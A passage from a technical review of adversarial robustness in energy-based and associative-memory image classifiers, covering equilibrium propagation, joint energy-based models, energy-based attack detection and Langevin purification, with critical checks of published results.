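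Thériault and Tantari instead attribute the MNIST results to the type of memory. In the feature regime, an attacker can draw the state towards one noisy example that is useless by itself. In the prototype regime, each example resembles the pattern, so a state that ends at an example has still recovered the pattern. This plausibly explains why high-$n$ attacks produce digits rather than speckle. It does not show that high-$n$ classifiers are hard to fool, because the teacher has only one pattern. With ten kinds of digit, a state could end at a good prototype of the wrong digit. Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that a full account of misclassification needs a teacher with at least two patterns.

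Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, includes the same robustness analysis. Its newer chapters cover how RBMs and dense memories learn from data and how to train them faster.

### Recent claims about memories under attack

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, considers an attacker who keeps flipping bits while the memory is settling. The network updates randomly chosen units, and one sweep is $N$ such updates. For $P$ stored patterns, the theorem states that the memory still retrieves the right one if the attacker flips at most a fraction $\rho$ of the bits per sweep, with

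$$\rho < \frac{c}{2}, \qquad c = \frac1n - \frac{2(n-1)P}{N^{n-1}}.$$

With few patterns the limit is about $1/(2n)$, or 17% for $n=3$ and 1.7% for $n=30$. Gaikwad notes that this guarantee is conservative, so the real tolerance may be higher. The starting state must also be close enough to the target that no other pattern has a comparable overlap.

The proof sketch seems to support a weaker result than the theorem states. It bounds the number of wrong bits after each sweep by $(1-c)$ times the previous number plus $\rho N$. That bound converges to $\rho N/c$ rather than zero. With $n=3$, few patterns and $\rho=0.1$, it allows 30% of the bits to stay wrong for as long as the attack continues. Full recovery would follow only if the attacker stops while the state is still in the right basin.

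A large storage capacity does not provide such a guarantee. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* cites a proof that dense memories can store exponentially many patterns, but with polynomial energies of finite $n$ the basins of attraction may shrink and vanish.

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026), in *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, describe a network that encodes a photograph, reduces each code value to its sign, lets a Hopfield-type network settle, and decodes the result. They report that its reconstruction errors under attacks, noise and other damage are much lower than those of two rival memory models, often by a factor of ten. They also prove that the energy never rises as the network settles, which shows that it comes to rest but not that it reaches the right memory.

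The sign step could also mask gradients, so the comparison is convincing only if the attacker replaced that step with a smooth function or used a gradient-free method.

### Equilibrium propagation

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested networks that really do settle before they answer. Each had four convolutional layers with connections running both up and down between neighbouring layers, followed by a separate layer that reads out the label. The connections define a function $\Phi(x,s)$ of the image $x$ and the unit values $s$, which is essentially the sum of each weight times the values at its two ends. The units update by

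$$s_{t+1} = \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}(x, s_t).$$

At a resting point $s_*$ the two sides are equal, so the energy $E(x,s) = \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 - \Phi(x,s)$ has zero slope with respect to $s$.

Equilibrium propagation trains the weights by comparing two kinds of settling. In the free phase the image stays fixed and the units settle without any information about the label. In the nudged phase the network starts from that resting point and settles again, with a small extra term $-\beta L$ added to $\Phi$, where $L$ is the loss on the true label. This pulls the output slightly towards the right answer. The version used here also runs an opposite nudge with $-\beta$. For a single weight between units $i$ and $j$, the update is proportional to

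$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big[(s_i s_j)_{+\beta} - (s_i s_j)_{-\beta}\Big].$$

If the product is 0.52 after the helpful nudge and 0.48 after the harmful one, with $\beta=0.1$, the difference divided by $2\beta$ is 0.2, so the weight increases. Updating a weight requires only the values of the two units it connects, which makes the method attractive for low-power analogue hardware. The rule resembles contrastive divergence, but it compares better and worse answers rather than data and reconstructions.

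For a small $\beta$, this difference approximates the gradient of the loss at the resting point. Backpropagation through the settling steps would give nearly the same gradient, so if these networks are robust, the feedback connections are a more likely cause than the learning rule. Mansingh and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the two, because their backpropagation baseline has four convolutional layers, no feedback, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. To separate them, they would need to train the same feedback network by backpropagation.

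### Differentiating through the settling steps

To attack such a network, one treats each update as another layer. Let $f = \partial\Phi/\partial s$ be the update and $G_t$ the matrix of derivatives of the state after $t$ steps with respect to the pixels. Then

$$G_{t+1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\,G_t.$$

The first term appears at every step because the image stays fixed, exactly as in the one-unit example. If the network settles, $G_t$ approaches

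$$\Big(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The inverse is large in directions where the network settles slowly. A stable resting point can therefore still be very sensitive to the image.

Mansingh and colleagues ran 20-step PGD using the prediction after different numbers of settling updates. The attack grew stronger with more updates and levelled off at 60 to 70 updates. The one-unit example shows a similar pattern, with ten updates capturing only 65% of its final gradient and 70 capturing nearly all of it. If the resting point had made the gradients useless, the attack should have weakened as the network approached it. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of gradient masking, and results from the black-box attack Square give further support.

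### Results on small photographs

The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate, had no adversarial training either. The average covers four kinds of attack at all strengths.

| Network | Clean | Average under attack | PGD, L2 0.31 | PGD, L2 0.49 | PGD, L2 1.00 | Square, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation | 88% | 58% | 63% | 44% | 15% | 47% |
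| Backpropagation | 88% | 43% | 31% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Vision transformer | 85% | 51% | 48% | 36% | 19% | 15% |
| Adversarial training, L2 0.5 | 82% | 60% | 79% | 71% | 35% | 50% |
| Adversarial training, L2 1.0 | 74% | 61% | 76% | 72% | 52% | 55% |

At an L2 budget of 0.49, the network trained by equilibrium propagation trails the best adversarially trained network by 28 percentage points, and at 1.00 it trails by 37. At the larger budget it is also barely better than its backpropagation counterpart and worse than the transformer. The two training methods look nearly equal on average because the averages include weak attacks that have little effect. Equilibrium propagation still improves greatly on ordinary backpropagation at moderate budgets, and it did not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

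The average also gives a quarter of its weight to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which should reduce accuracy to almost zero if its search works. Under the strongest setting, the network trained by equilibrium propagation kept 29% accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 8% on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 is harder, with 100 classes. The search probably failed on many CIFAR-100 images, and each failure counts as robustness in the average.

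The published averages also do not follow from the accuracies that Mansingh and colleagues list. The 16 accuracies under attack for equilibrium propagation on CIFAR-10 average 49%, not the published 58%. The same calculation gives 26% for backpropagation and 53% for the better adversarially trained network. The published averages may include clean accuracy or weaker attacks. Some adversarially trained networks also score higher under a weak PGD attack than on clean images (79% against 74% in one case), which suggests that the clean and attacked accuracies come from different measurements.

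AutoAttack should be the most demanding test. Its accuracies at four L-infinity budgets were:

| Data and network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, equilibrium propagation | 86% | 63% | 44% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, backpropagation | 56% | 20% | 6% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, L2 1.0 | 78% | 72% | 52% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100, equilibrium propagation | 51% | 27% | 10% | 6% |
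| CIFAR-100, backpropagation | 38% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training, L2 1.0 | 57% | 51% | 35% | 26% |

The top row is identical to the same network's results under L2 PGD at all four strengths, which may be a copying error. On CIFAR-10, the other two undefended networks did worse under AutoAttack at 5/255 than under L2 PGD at 1.00, but the network trained by equilibrium propagation appears to do three times as well (44% against 15%). The CIFAR-100 results don't have this problem, and they show equilibrium propagation with only a small advantage over backpropagation at 5/255 and none at 8/255.

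Even the comparison at 8/255 gives equilibrium propagation an advantage. A change of 8/255 to every colour value of a 32-by-32 photograph has an L2 norm of 1.74, but the adversarial baselines were trained with L2 budgets of only 0.5 and 1.0. A baseline trained against L-infinity attacks would be a fairer comparison.

The network did better against ordinary image damage. On a version of CIFAR-10 with standard corruptions at increasing severity, Mansingh and colleagues found it more accurate than every other network for all corruptions except changes in contrast. The other networks included a transformer trained with random image alterations similar to some of the corruptions. The adversarially trained networks did poorly.

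Mansingh and colleagues attribute the robustness to wide basins of attraction, which they propose to measure with an "uncertainty exponent" $\alpha$. In the usual definition, the probability that a random change of size $\epsilon$ sends the network to a different resting point is proportional to $\epsilon^\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, halving the change halves this probability, but with $\alpha=0.1$ the reduction is only 7%. Their formula instead makes the probability of reaching the same resting point proportional to $\epsilon^\alpha$, which must be a slip, because tiny changes would then be the most disruptive. They did not measure the exponent. It would fit the corruption results better than the attack results, because it averages over random changes, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

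### Settled states and the energy of an image

Deep equilibrium models suggest that settling alone does not make a network robust. Such a model replaces a stack of layers with one layer and uses a numerical solver to find a state $z_*$ that the layer leaves unchanged, $z_* = f(z_*, x)$. According to Mansingh and colleagues, experiments contradicted researchers' expectation that these states would act as attractors and resist small changes to the input, and later work usually added adversarial training or other techniques to obtain robustness. They also note that several evaluations used approximate gradients through the solver, so even the reported robustness may be too high. The sensitivity of $z_*$ to the image contains the same inverse matrix as before, so having a stable state does not limit that sensitivity.

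Neither kind of network defines a normalised probability over images. In equilibrium propagation, the energy ranks the possible internal states for a given image, and training changes it only to improve the label, not to lower the energy of real photographs or raise that of strange ones. There is therefore no reason to expect an attacked image to settle at an unusually high energy, and a monitor could not use that energy to reject the image the way it might use an RBM's free energy.

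## The Joint Energy-based Model and the energy of attacked images

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained deep networks whose energy defines a probability over photographs. A classifier built from one of these networks resisted attacks it was not trained on. Their CIFAR-10 network gives an image a separate energy for each of the ten classes. Training lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images produced by Langevin sampling. About 95% of the sampling chains continue from a buffer of earlier samples, and the rest start from random noise.

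To classify an attacked photograph, Du and Mordatch ran ten Langevin steps from it under each class, let each colour value change by at most 0.03, and chose the class with the lowest final energy. Under a 20-step L-infinity PGD attack, this method was more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues at budgets above 13/255. But it labelled only 49.6% of clean photographs correctly, so at the budget where the two classifiers were equally accurate, both were wrong at least half the time. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually uses a budget of 8/255, so the adversarially trained network was more accurate in the range it was probably trained for.

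The PGD attack left out the ten sampling steps, and Du and Mordatch report that including them made the attack less successful. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, so the gradients through the sampling steps were probably a poor guide for the attack. Part of the robustness may also be unrelated to sampling. To keep training stable, Du and Mordatch limited how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, which limits how fast the energy can change with the image.

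Langevin sampling also repaired random damage, removing salt-and-pepper noise and filling in masked areas, but it changed the object in the picture in about 30% of cases. It did so in about 10% of cases even when sampling started from an undamaged photograph.

### Reading a classifier as an energy function

Accuracy near 50% made such a model impractical as a classifier. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, found a way to keep most of an ordinary classifier's accuracy. A classifier gives each image $x$ a list of scores $f(x)[y]$, called logits, one for each label $y$. The Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) reads these scores as energies:

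$$E(x,y) = -f(x)[y], \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}.$$

The joint energy $E(x,y)$ belongs to an image together with a label. The marginal energy $E(x)$ belongs to the image alone, and it comes from summing over the labels just as an RBM's free energy comes from summing over hidden states. The label probabilities stay the same as in the ordinary classifier:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)[y']}}.$$

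Adding 5 to every logit of an image changes none of its label probabilities but lowers its marginal energy by 5. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it does not control this overall level. JEM's training uses that freedom to model the images. It splits the log-likelihood into two parts,

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x),$$

and minimises the loss

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + E(x) - E(\hat x),$$

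where $\hat x$ is an image from Langevin sampling. The first term is the usual classification loss, which needs no sampling. The other two lower the energy of real images and raise that of sampled ones.

This split greatly affects accuracy. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. When Grathwohl and colleagues instead trained the network to model the images of each class, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

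The sampling only roughly approximates Langevin dynamics. Each update uses 20 steps that move the image by the full slope of the energy and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. For steps of that size, the Langevin formula requires a standard deviation of 1.41, which would overwhelm images whose values run from -1 to 1. With noise 141 times smaller, the sampler mostly moves the image toward lower energy. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer a valid sampler, so the trained energy need not closely match the true distribution of images.

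### How well JEM withstands attacks

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked 300 test photographs with 40-step PGD from 20 random starts, searching for the smallest perturbation size that fooled each model. They tested JEM as a plain classifier and with one or ten sampling steps before classification. These steps were meant to move an attacked image back to a more probable one nearby. For the versions with sampling, they averaged the predictions over five random runs and gave the attacker the gradients through the sampling steps.

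JEM without sampling steps was noticeably more robust than the ordinary classifier under both L-infinity and L2 attacks. Adding one sampling step increased its robustness, and ten steps increased it further. At many attack budgets, JEM was still less robust than networks adversarially trained for the norm being tested, although the same JEM was tested under both norms. Grathwohl and colleagues report these results as curves. With 300 photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance.

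Two attacks that use no gradients served as a check for gradient masking. PGD was more successful than either, so its gradients were useful, but it may not have found the smallest possible changes. JEM's network consists of piecewise linear units, so the slope of each logit is constant within small regions and changes abruptly between them. Differentiating through a sampling step misses these abrupt changes, so the attacker may misjudge how a change to the image will alter the sampler's path.

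In another test, they attacked JEM without sampling, then classified the attacked images after one or ten sampling steps. Sampling restored the correct label for many images. However, the attack did not account for sampling, and its search for the smallest successful perturbation budget leaves images barely across the decision boundary.

JEM looks much weaker in a later comparison. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 7.28% accuracy for JEM under PGD, against 0.06% for a standard classifier and 55.08% for an adversarially trained one. JEM is therefore not a substitute for adversarial training. This result is consistent with the earlier curves, because JEM can be well ahead of an undefended classifier at small perturbation budgets and still fail on most images at a larger one.

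JEM's robustness also seems to vary with how it is trained. According to *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), training with Langevin samples can make the energy smooth around real data, which would explain why small changes have less effect. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) reports that more sampling steps per update made its models less robust. Longer chains reach images that look more like real data, and raising the energy that close to the data makes the energy landscape steeper there.

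That paper found its own variant, SADA-JEM, about as robust as the original JEM under PGD, but Jiang and colleagues measured 43.64% for SADA-JEM, six times their figure for JEM. Different training runs or attack settings might explain the disagreement.

A classifier can also reach this much robustness without generative training. *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) tested a classifier that compares an image's features with fixed, widely spaced class centres. It withstood PGD better than JEM did even when trained discriminatively, and generative training made it more robust still.

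### Do attacked images have high or low energy?

The argument for sampling before classification assumes that attacked images are improbable under the model. Jiang and colleagues likewise place attacked images in regions of low density and high energy. However, Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that untargeted attacks on classifiers produced images with lower energy than natural ones, and that this energy fell further as the attack grew stronger.

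The two claims concern different energies. Jiang and colleagues plot the joint energy $E(x,y)$, while the probability of an image depends on the marginal energy $E(x)$. The classification loss is exactly the difference between them:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = E(x,y) - E(x).$$

An untargeted attack tries to increase this loss. It can do so by raising the joint energy with the true label, lowering the marginal energy, or both.

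Take a classifier with three labels and a photograph of a cat. The next table gives possible logits before and after an attack:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Joint energy with "cat" | Marginal energy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 4 | 1 | -8 | -8.02 | Cat, 98% |
| At the decision boundary | 6 | 6 | 1 | -6 | -6.70 | Tie |
| Well past the boundary | 5 | 12 | 1 | -5 | -12.00 | Dog, 99.9% |
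| Matched to the clean energy | 4 | 8 | 1 | -4 | -8.02 | Dog, 98% |

When the attack goes well past the boundary, the joint energy with the true label rises by 3 and the marginal energy falls by about 4. The image is now a worse match for "cat", but the model assigns it about 54 times the probability of the original photograph. Jiang and colleagues are therefore right about the joint energy, but a higher joint energy does not show that the attacked image is improbable.

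The marginal energy falls because it depends mostly on the largest logit. With ten labels, $-E(x)$ exceeds the largest logit by at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Once "dog" has the largest logit, every further step that raises it lowers the marginal energy by nearly as much, and nothing in an untargeted attack's objective limits these steps. This fits Beadini and Masi's finding that stronger attacks produce images that are more probable under the model. Those images need not be realistic, because ordinary training does not teach the classifier to model images.

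Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, studied this during adversarial training. They also found that untargeted attacks produced images with lower energy than the original data, while targeted attacks produced images with higher energy. The loss formula helps explain the difference, because a targeted attack towards label $t$ tries to reduce $E(x,t) - E(x)$, so a higher marginal energy helps the attacker. In the table, the energy also rises on the way to the boundary, from -8.02 to -6.70, because the attack has to weaken the leading label before another can replace it. An untargeted attack that stops at the boundary, as DeepFool does, could well leave the image with a higher energy than it had before.

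None of this settles how the marginal energy behaves in JEM itself. JEM's training raises the energy of improbable-looking images that the sampler finds, which could weaken the effect but would not remove it unless the sampler also reached the images an attacker makes.

Low marginal energy is a problem for sampling as a repair. A sampling step, apart from its noise, moves the image in the direction

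$$-\nabla_x E(x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\nabla_x f(x)[k],$$

which is an average of the directions that raise each logit, weighted by the current label probabilities. If the model is 99.9% sure of "dog", the step raises the "dog" logit almost exclusively. A few such steps can rescue an image close to the boundary, but they are more likely to reinforce a confident mistake than to undo it.

### Energy as an alarm

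A detector could flag any image with an unusual energy. The joint energy with the true label rises in all three attacks in the table, but a detector cannot use it because computing it requires the true label. A detector can compute the joint energy with the predicted label, but this adds little because it is nearly the same as the marginal energy when the classifier is confident.

Even without an attacker, the marginal energy separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones rather poorly. The usual measure is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher energy than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a JEM trained on CIFAR-10, Grathwohl and colleagues report:

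| Unfamiliar images | JEM, marginal energy | JEM, slope of the energy | Ordinary classifier, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The score in the middle column identifies images around which the energy changes quickly. The score in the last column identifies images that an ordinary classifier does not label confidently, and it did better than the marginal energy on two of the three sets.

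*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the training and found AUROCs of only 0.568 and 0.608 for house numbers, even at the best checkpoint examined in each of two runs. At several other checkpoints the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the model tended to rate house numbers as more probable than the kind of photograph it was trained on. In one run, the AUROC rose from 0.418 at epoch 85 to 0.568 at epoch 105 and fell back to 0.497 at epoch 115, while classification accuracy stayed above 92%. At epoch 105 the average energies of the two kinds of image differed by only 0.05. Grathwohl and colleagues' conclusion that JEM consistently assigns higher likelihoods to familiar data now looks too strong for house numbers.

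A detector that flags high energy would miss an untargeted attack that lowers the energy. Beadini and Masi therefore flag low energy instead, and report that this makes untargeted attacks easy to detect. They then defeat this method with their own attack, High-Energy PGD, which fools the classifier while keeping the energy close to that of natural data.

The last row of the table shows why this is possible. The attacked image gets the wrong label with 98% confidence, and its marginal energy is exactly that of the clean photograph. No threshold on that energy, high or low, could separate the two. One way to search for such an image is to maximise

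$$-\log p(y \mid x') - \lambda\,\big(E(x') - E_0\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is the true label, $E_0$ is a typical energy for natural images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about matching it. Both terms depend only on the logits, so the attacker can differentiate them exactly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values to adjust, and the attacker needs only a wrong label and one particular energy. Whether both are achievable within a small budget depends on the network, so a proper test has to report how often the combined attack succeeds.

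In tests on other generative classifiers, the success of likelihood detectors depended heavily on what the attacks targeted. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, detectors based on an image's likelihood caught 100% of attacked MNIST digits once the attacks had reduced accuracy to zero. This result holds only for the three attacks tested. Fetaya and colleagues aimed attacks at both the classifier and their detector. These attacks fooled both on some digits and on every CIFAR-10 photograph.

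The slope of the energy might be a harder target, because the attacker would have to control it as well as the label. A gradient-based attack would also have to differentiate the slope, and in a piecewise linear network that second derivative misses the jumps described above. A fair test would therefore need smooth substitutes for the units or a gradient-free search.

### Unstable training and newer variants

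JEM is difficult to train, which affects how one should read all these results. Grathwohl and colleagues regularly saw their models diverge and had to restart them with a lower learning rate or more sampling steps. Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, attributes this instability to poor samples, which make the real and sampled images contribute very unequally to each update. The paper proposes a training procedure that balances the two contributions.

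Knopov trained the model four times without such a correction. Two runs used the standard sampler, and two used an alternative that takes extra descent steps without noise. All four used 40 sampling steps from the start, the larger number that Grathwohl and colleagues had adopted to stabilize late training. The standard runs reached 92.88% and 92.45% accuracy, close to the original 92.9%, but all four runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. Knopov's logs recorded the collapse of two runs, in which test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within one epoch.

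The energy of the sampled images jumped from about -0.3 to about 38 in these collapses, while that of real images moved by only about 1. This fits an explanation Grathwohl and colleagues suggested, in which a stored sample with an abnormally high energy produces an enormous gradient that disrupts the weights. Knopov had not kept the records that would identify the sample, so the cause remains unproven. The alternative sampler gave no detectable advantage.

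If the ranking of house numbers against ordinary photographs can reverse within 20 epochs, JEM's robust accuracy may also depend on when training stopped. A robustness comparison between JEM and another defence should cover several runs and checkpoints, because one trained JEM is a small sample.

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture but different mixtures of the two training objectives. The objectives' gradients could differ by orders of magnitude, which destabilised training until the team rescaled one to match the other. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they trained JEM on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder to make the computation feasible. Intermediate mixtures matched people best on six comparisons with human vision, including one with distorted images. Attacking such a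 series of models would extend the test suggested earlier for RBMs, which trains one architecture in two ways.

JEMs can now be trained without a sampling loop. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) trained some JEMs with energy discrepancy, which compares the energy of each real record with the energies of randomly perturbed copies. This method doesn't need long sampling chains or gradients with respect to the input. Across 29 datasets, the energy-based models classified competitively but generated less realistic records than the other models in the study.

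This lower-compute training could make JEM less robust. Langevin sampling looks for inputs to which the model wrongly gives a low energy, which is similar to what an untargeted attacker does. Random perturbations are much less likely to produce such inputs.

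## Cleaning attacked images by Langevin sampling

Purification cleans an image before a classifier labels it. Its main attraction is that it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. In an early test, *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2015) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to turn attacked MNIST digits back into the originals. The attacks had fooled each of the paper's four classifiers on at least 99.6% of digits. Cleaning reduced the error rates to between 2.2% and 9.2%. A denoising autoencoder trained to remove only random noise did nearly as well, with error rates between 4.9% and 11.5%.

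Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one network. They again found adversarial examples, and these needed smaller changes than before. On their measure, average distortion was 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone and 0.038 to 0.051 for the combined networks.

The chain rule shows how cleaning can make an attack easier. Let $T$ be the purifier, $J$ its Jacobian at the image $x$, and $z = T(x)$ the cleaned image. The attacker's gradient is then

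$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \nabla_z L.$$

If the purifier doubles small changes in a direction that matters to the classifier, the attacker needs a change only half as large. Gu and Rigazio suggest that their autoencoder had such weak spots because its training ignored the labels. They preferred to train the classifier itself with a penalty on each layer's sensitivity. With this penalty, an attacker needed a larger distortion, between 0.102 and 0.107.

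### Long runs and many chains

Sampling from an energy-based model might avoid this problem, because a long random run gradually loses its dependence on the starting image. JEM ran at most ten sampling steps before classifying. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, proposed running 1,500. Their defence works as follows:

1. Train an energy-based model on unlabelled photographs, and train an ordinary classifier separately on labelled ones. Neither trains on attacked images.
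2. Start 150 Langevin chains from the image to be classified, each with its own random noise, and run each for 1,500 steps.
3. Pass the 150 resulting images to the classifier, average its logits, and choose the label with the highest average.

With $f$ for the classifier's logits and $\hat x_h$ for the end of chain $h$, the averaged logits are

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{h=1}^{150} f(\hat x_h).$$

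Averaging over many chains matters because a borderline image can get different labels from different chains. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 chains but was consistently correct with about 150. With too few chains, an evaluator could mistake a chance misclassification for a successful attack.

Most energy-based models are unsuitable for such long runs because their samples look realistic after the number of steps used in training, but the colours become unnaturally intense if sampling continues. Hill and colleagues trained their model for the first 50,000 batches with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate. The first phase taught the model to produce realistic samples in short runs, and the second gradually made the long-run samples resemble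 them. With a model trained using Adam throughout, accuracy did not stay high after long sampling, even on clean images.

### Forgetting the perturbation but keeping the class

A Langevin chain that runs long enough produces a sample from the model's distribution, whatever its starting point. This erases the original picture along with the attacker's perturbation, so with ten equally common classes, the final label would be right only about 10% of the time.

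The defence therefore depends on an intermediate stage, when the chain has lost the image's small details but still shows, say, a horse. If low-energy regions correspond to kinds of object, with higher energy between them, a chain can stay within one region for a long time before it crosses to another, which physicists call metastability.

Suppose the influence of small details, including the perturbation, shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 300 steps, and a chain leaves its class once in 10,000 steps on average. After 100 steps, 72% of the perturbation's influence remains. After 1,500 steps, less than 1% remains and only 14% of the chains have changed class, so the average over 150 chains should still give the right label. After 10,000 steps, 63% of the chains have changed class. These rates are invented, but the measured results followed a similar pattern. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost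 no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at about 2,000 steps. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 95.3% without sampling to 84.1% after 1,500 steps.

The size of the noise also helps explain why ten steps do so little. Each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every colour value. Over ten steps this adds up to about 0.032, roughly the attacker's budget of 8/255 (0.031), and random noise has far less effect than an attack of the same size. Over 1,500 steps the noise alone would reach 0.39, enough to ruin the picture if the slope of the energy did not keep moving it back towards realistic images.

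Using a separate energy model also avoids a weakness of JEM, in which an attack that raises a wrong logit can make the image more probable. Hill and colleagues found that attacked images had only slightly higher energy than natural ones under their separate model, so energy alone gives little reason to expect a chain to undo the attack.

The argument about forgetting has a more serious gap, because the perturbation only has to push enough chains into another class's region early in the 1,500 steps. Metastability would then keep those chains in the wrong class as well as it keeps others in the right one, and the final images would show no trace of the attack. Similarly, the attacked image in the toy RBM settled on the far side of a tipping point.

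### Accuracy under the original adaptive attack

Hill and colleagues tested the defence with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their attack combined expectation over transformation with BPDA, which here treats the cleaned image as equal to the input when it computes the gradient. It took 50 PGD steps, averaged the gradient over 15 chains at each step, and tried five random starts. They counted a wrong label as a success only if it persisted with 150 chains.

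On CIFAR-10, the defence correctly classified 84.12% of clean photographs and 54.90% of attacked ones. On SVHN's house numbers, it correctly classified 92.23% and 67.55%. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy was only 51.66%, and Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) report a robust accuracy of 26.10% in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. For comparison, the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10, and the best of the adversarially trained networks that Hill and colleagues listed had 62.5%.

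These were strong results for a classifier that had no robustness of its own. When an attack targeted only the classifier, its accuracy was zero without purification and 78.91% with it. Under the same kind of attack, JEM's accuracy was only 23.8% even when Hill and colleagues gave it 1,500 Langevin steps, probably because its images do not stay realistic over long runs.

One of their explanations should have raised doubts about the adaptive attack. They measured the sampling process's Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which tiny differences grow between two runs with the same noise. At the noise level they used, it was slightly above zero, so tiny differences grow exponentially and the process is chaotic. They counted this as protection because BPDA cannot get informative gradients through a chaotic process. But that is gradient masking, and a process that amplifies tiny differences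 could even help an attacker who computes its gradients exactly.

The defence was also slow. Running 1,500 steps on 100 images took about 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card, or 0.13 seconds per image for one chain. Classifying an image with 150 chains therefore took about 20 seconds. One random start of the attack used 750 chains, which took about 98 seconds per image, and the whole CIFAR-10 test set took four cards about two and a half days. A model as large as JEM would have taken 20 to 30 times as long to sample.

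### Short runs guided by a learned score

Yoon and colleagues thought that runs of more than 1,000 steps were impractical, so they replaced the energy with a network that directly estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. This direction is called the score:

$$s(x) \approx \nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x E(x).$$

Training the score network requires no Langevin sampling. One adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a training image $x$, which gives $\tilde x$, and minimises

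$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^4}\,\big\lVert \tilde x + \sigma^2 s(\tilde x) - x\big\rVert^2.$$

The network learns which way to move a noisy image to recover the original. Yoon and colleagues argue that this works better for purification than learning an energy, because a model can estimate the energy fairly well and still get its slope wrong.

To clean an image, they add Gaussian noise once and then follow the score without further noise:

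$$x_0 = x + \varepsilon, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1}).$$

The step size $\alpha_{t-1}$ adapts to how quickly the score changes. The procedure runs ten times with different draws of $\varepsilon$, and the classifier's probabilities are averaged over the runs. A few steps are enough, because the aim is to remove noise from one image rather than to sample from the whole distribution.

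The initial noise turned out to be crucial. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Added noise | Clean | Attack on classifier only | BPDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 86.34% | 57.73% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 75.80% | 69.67% |

They chose a level of 0.25. With 100 attack steps instead of 40, robust accuracy at that level was 69.71%, well above the 54.90% of the long Langevin runs. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 60.66% on clean images and 39.72% under attack. In the top row of the table, an attack on the classifier alone left 67% accuracy while the adaptive attack left 6%, which shows how misleading it can be to attack only the classifier.

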